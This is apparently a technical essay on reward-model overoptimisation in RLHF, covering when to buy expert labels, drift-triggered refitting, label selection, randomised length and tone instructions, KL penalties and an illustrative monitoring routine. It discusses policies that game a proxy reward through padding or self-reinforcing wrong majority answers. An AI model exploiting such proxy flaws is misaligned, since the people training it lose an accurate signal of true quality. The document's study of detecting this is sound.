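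*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated labelling with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of its answers in place of people, and a much smaller reward model trained on those labels. After one round, the true reward collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

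Training the reward model on all four rounds' comparisons worked best, but that version had four times as much data as the first round. A version trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, which is a fairer test of timing, also avoided the collapse, so where the labels came from mattered as well as how many there were.

Policies that had over-optimized were hard to correct. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead of restarting from the base policy, the average true reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite the newer labels. It is therefore risky to wait until over-optimization is obvious before collecting labels.

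*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a much larger reduction in labels. Its method updates a 9-billion-parameter policy and its reward model after every 64 choices, and picks which responses to compare partly by how uncertain the reward model is. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a baseline trained on 200,000 choices, all between responses from the base policy. The method also adds a small positive term to the training signal, without which online training eventually got worse, so the tenfold reduction isn't due to timing alone. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices and also judged the final policies, and human experts would be less consistent. The thousandfold reduction that the abstract gives for a million labels is an extrapolation.

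More frequent updates can give worse results. *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refining the policy after every 5% of the data was unstable, while refining it after every 20% worked. Ackermann and colleagues likewise got better final results from refitting every 100,000 samples than from refitting more often. They suspect this is because they reset part of PPO at each refit, which then needs time to recover. Asghari and colleagues adjust their models in small steps without restarting, which may be why they can update so often.

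Updating the reward model can prevent a collapse in accuracy, even without a careful schedule. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained with a frozen reward model had its accuracy on a set of maths problems fall from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its training reward rose to nearly 1. When the reward model was updated alongside the policy, accuracy ended at 58.05%.

A fixed interval will be too short when the policy is barely moving and too long when it is moving fast. The alternative is to act when a measure of drift passes a threshold. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a trigger to rebalance the dimensions of its reward. The trigger never fired during the first epoch, and the runs with and without it were within a point of each other. With the larger reward model, the run without the trigger lost 8.1 points of win rate between the second and fifth epochs,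 while the run with it kept improving. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses a trigger to decide when to revise the scoring rubric. It beat the best fixed schedule with fewer updates, and the average gap between revisions shrank from 27 policy training steps in the first half to 21 in the second.

Neither system collects expert labels when its trigger fires, and neither trigger measures features such as length. They support acting on drift in general, but they don't show which drift measure would best indicate when a developer should collect expert labels.

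### Which responses to label

Given a budget for one round, a developer might label the responses the proxy is least certain about. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for labeling nearly tied pairs, because their labels are the hardest to predict, and gives a guarantee on the number of labels needed.

Selecting pairs for expert labeling by uncertainty works less well for spurious features. A reward model that has learned to reward length may score a padded answer well above the original with high confidence, and other reward models trained on the same data would probably agree. Uncertainty-based selection would then skip the pair, even though an expert label on it would be very informative.

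Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) choose which problems to label by how much the label would change the update (*When Self-Belief Misleads*). They train policies on maths with GRPO, using a reward that needs no expert labels because it treats the majority answer among the policy's own attempts as correct. Training on this reward alone improves the policy at first and then ruins it, because wrong majority answers are rewarded and become more common. For each problem, they measure the distance between the list of normalized rewards GRPO would use under the majority answer and the list it would use under the true answer.

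Suppose three of four attempts give one answer and the fourth gives another. If the majority is right, the distance is zero and a label would change nothing. If all four are wrong, the distance is 2, because the true answer gives every attempt the same reward and hence no signal. If only the fourth attempt is right, the distance is 4, because the label reverses the update. The distance is also zero when the error is the same for every response to a prompt, which makes distance a much better guide for training than the size of the error.

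Training still collapsed when they corrected a random selection of the wrong majority answers, but selecting by this distance gave the largest gains. That comparison used the true answers to make the selection, which nobody has before buying the labels. A practical version predicts the distance from signals such as answer agreement and response length. Wang and colleagues report consistent gains over training on majority answers alone when they have true answers for 20% of the problems. But maths problems have a single answer to check, so predicting where an expert would overturn a chat reward model is likely to be harder.

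Labels on deliberately chosen responses also can't be averaged as if they came from a random sample. If a developer labels only suspicious responses, $\hat b$ will overstate the proxy's error on ordinary ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most prediction-powered methods assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance, so adaptive sampling requires an extended method. The simplest safeguard is to reserve some labels in each round for randomly chosen responses and estimate the average error from those alone.

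### Assigning length and tone at random

Even a perfect random sample of the policy's answers shows only how the error correlates with length when the policy itself determines the length. To learn how the error changes when something else determines it, the developer can intervene on length. For each prompt, she tosses a coin to decide whether to instruct the current policy to answer briefly or at length, and experts label the answers without seeing the instruction. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on the question, harder questions can't explain a difference between the two groups.

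Random assignment also makes better use of labels. If half the answers are 200 tokens longer than the other half, 100 labels give the error's slope to within about ±0.2 points per 100 tokens, an interval half as wide as the one from ordinary answers. The same 100 labels can also be used to estimate the effect of tone if 25 go to each combination of short or long and hedged or confident, which keeps the length and tone instructions uncorrelated. The difference in average error between the two lengths, or between the two tones, then has a standard error of 0.2. The estimate of how much more confidence matters in long answers is less precise, with a standard error of 0.4.

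This estimates the effect of the instruction on the proxy's error, including whatever the policy does to comply. In the padding example, the proxy gives 0.8 points per unit of length and only thoroughness has value. If a share $s$ of the extra length is padding, the proxy's error changes by

$$0.8-(1-s)=s-0.2$$

for each unit. It rises by 0.8 if the policy complies with pure padding and falls by 0.2 if it complies with pure thoroughness. Among the base policy's own answers, padding accounts for a fifth of the difference in length, which is why the ordinary regression gave a slope of zero.

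Reinforcement learning may lengthen answers differently than an instruction does. A policy asked for a long answer might add a worked example, while the same policy might learn to restate the question during training. The estimate would then be correct for the instruction but wrong for the training run. The developer can check whether experts rate instructed long answers the same as equally long ones that the policy now writes without the instruction.

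The policy may also follow the instruction only partly. If the instruction asks for 200 extra tokens but the policy adds only 120, and the error rises by 0.6 points, dividing 0.6 by 120 gives an effect of 0.5 points per 100 tokens. This assumes that the instruction affects the error only through length, but a request for detail could easily make the tone more formal too. Assigning length and tone also gives no information about features that nobody thought to vary.

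Lamparth and colleagues point out that an ordinary regression correction removes an association rather than a feature's causal contribution. Random assignment comes closer to estimating that contribution. But none of the experiments on label timing and selection above used it, so the argument for using it during training so far rests on statistical reasoning rather than experimental results.

### What a stronger KL penalty buys

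A developer who can't afford new labels can raise beta to keep the policy closer to the old ones. In the normal model, drift is inversely proportional to beta, so doubling beta reduces a shift of two standard deviations to one. A set of 1,000 old labels is then worth 368 new ones instead of 18. Doubling beta also halves the gain in true reward, because the penalty slows improvements in thoroughness as much as increases in padding.

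The KL divergence is a poor substitute for measuring the features. If a feature is normally distributed and its variance doesn't change, its mean can move by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations. A KL divergence of 0.125 limits the shift to half a standard deviation, but a divergence of 10 allows a shift of up to about 4.5, which rules out very little. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) tracks the average output length alongside the KL divergence for a similar reason. It also notes that if the divergence keeps growing substantially despite the penalty, the penalty isn't preventing drift.

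Moving the KL reference after each refit keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model was last fitted, but lets it move further over the whole run. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, tuning beta in ordinary PPO helped but did not match this approach. With the full method, the win rate rose from 68.6% with two stages to 74.4% with four, then levelled off at 74.9% with five.

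That seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting from the base policy was safest. The difference may come from the penalties, since Wolf and colleagues set beta to 0.0001 and Ackermann and colleagues set it to 0.05. Reward scales differ, so these values aren't strictly comparable, but Wolf and colleagues' policies probably went much further wrong before each refit. A moving reference seems reasonable if each stage is short and the policy passes a check before the reference moves.

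### A monitoring routine for 1,000 labels

The routine below combines these pieces, with illustrative numbers. Every 25 steps, the developer uses software to measure length, stated confidence and agreement with users' mistakes on a fixed set of 500 prompts. She records each feature's shift in units of that feature's standard deviation within prompts.

Before training, she buys 300 expert labels, 100 on ordinary base-policy responses and 200 on responses with randomly assigned length and tone. She uses the 200 to estimate the slopes for the correction and the 100 to estimate the corrected score's average error at the start of training.

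She buys another 100 labels on randomly chosen current responses whenever a tracked feature has moved by half a standard deviation since the last check. At that point, the old labels keep 78% of their value if only one feature has moved. She also buys 100 labels after 200 steps without a check, in case the policy has changed in a way she isn't tracking.

Refitting starts when the corrected score's average error has risen by more than 0.28 points since the start. If errors have a standard deviation of 1, this is the 95% margin for the difference between the means of two samples of 100. A true rise of 0.4 would trigger refitting about 80% of the time. Over five checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly one in ten, which is acceptable because a false alarm only uses up some labels and causes a pause.

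| Step | Average length (tokens) | New labels | Rise in average error | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 300 | – | Fit the correction |
| 150 | 226 | 100 | 0.10 | Continue |
| 300 | 252 | 100 + 100 randomized | 0.45 | Refit, return to step 150 |

Length, which has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, triggers both checks in this run. At step 300 the error has risen too far, so the developer buys 100 more labels for answers with randomly assigned lengths. The long answers are 120 tokens longer than the short ones, and the corrected score overrates them by 0.6 points more. She therefore adds 0.5 points per 100 tokens to the length penalty and resumes from step 150, the last checkpoint that passed.

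The new slope has a margin of ±0.33, so the added penalty could be far too small or too large, which makes the next check important. Length also explains only 0.26 of the 0.45-point rise, since answers grew by 52 tokens at 0.5 points per 100 tokens. The rest could come from chance, confidence, agreement or something untracked, so she should read some of the worst-scored answers before training resumes.

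She has used 600 labels. The remaining 400 are enough for two more checks if each leads to a refit, or four if none does. If she also wants to know whether the correction helped, she needs to save some of them for a policy trained without it, because distinguishing success from substitution requires measuring the true reward and the untargeted features of both policies.
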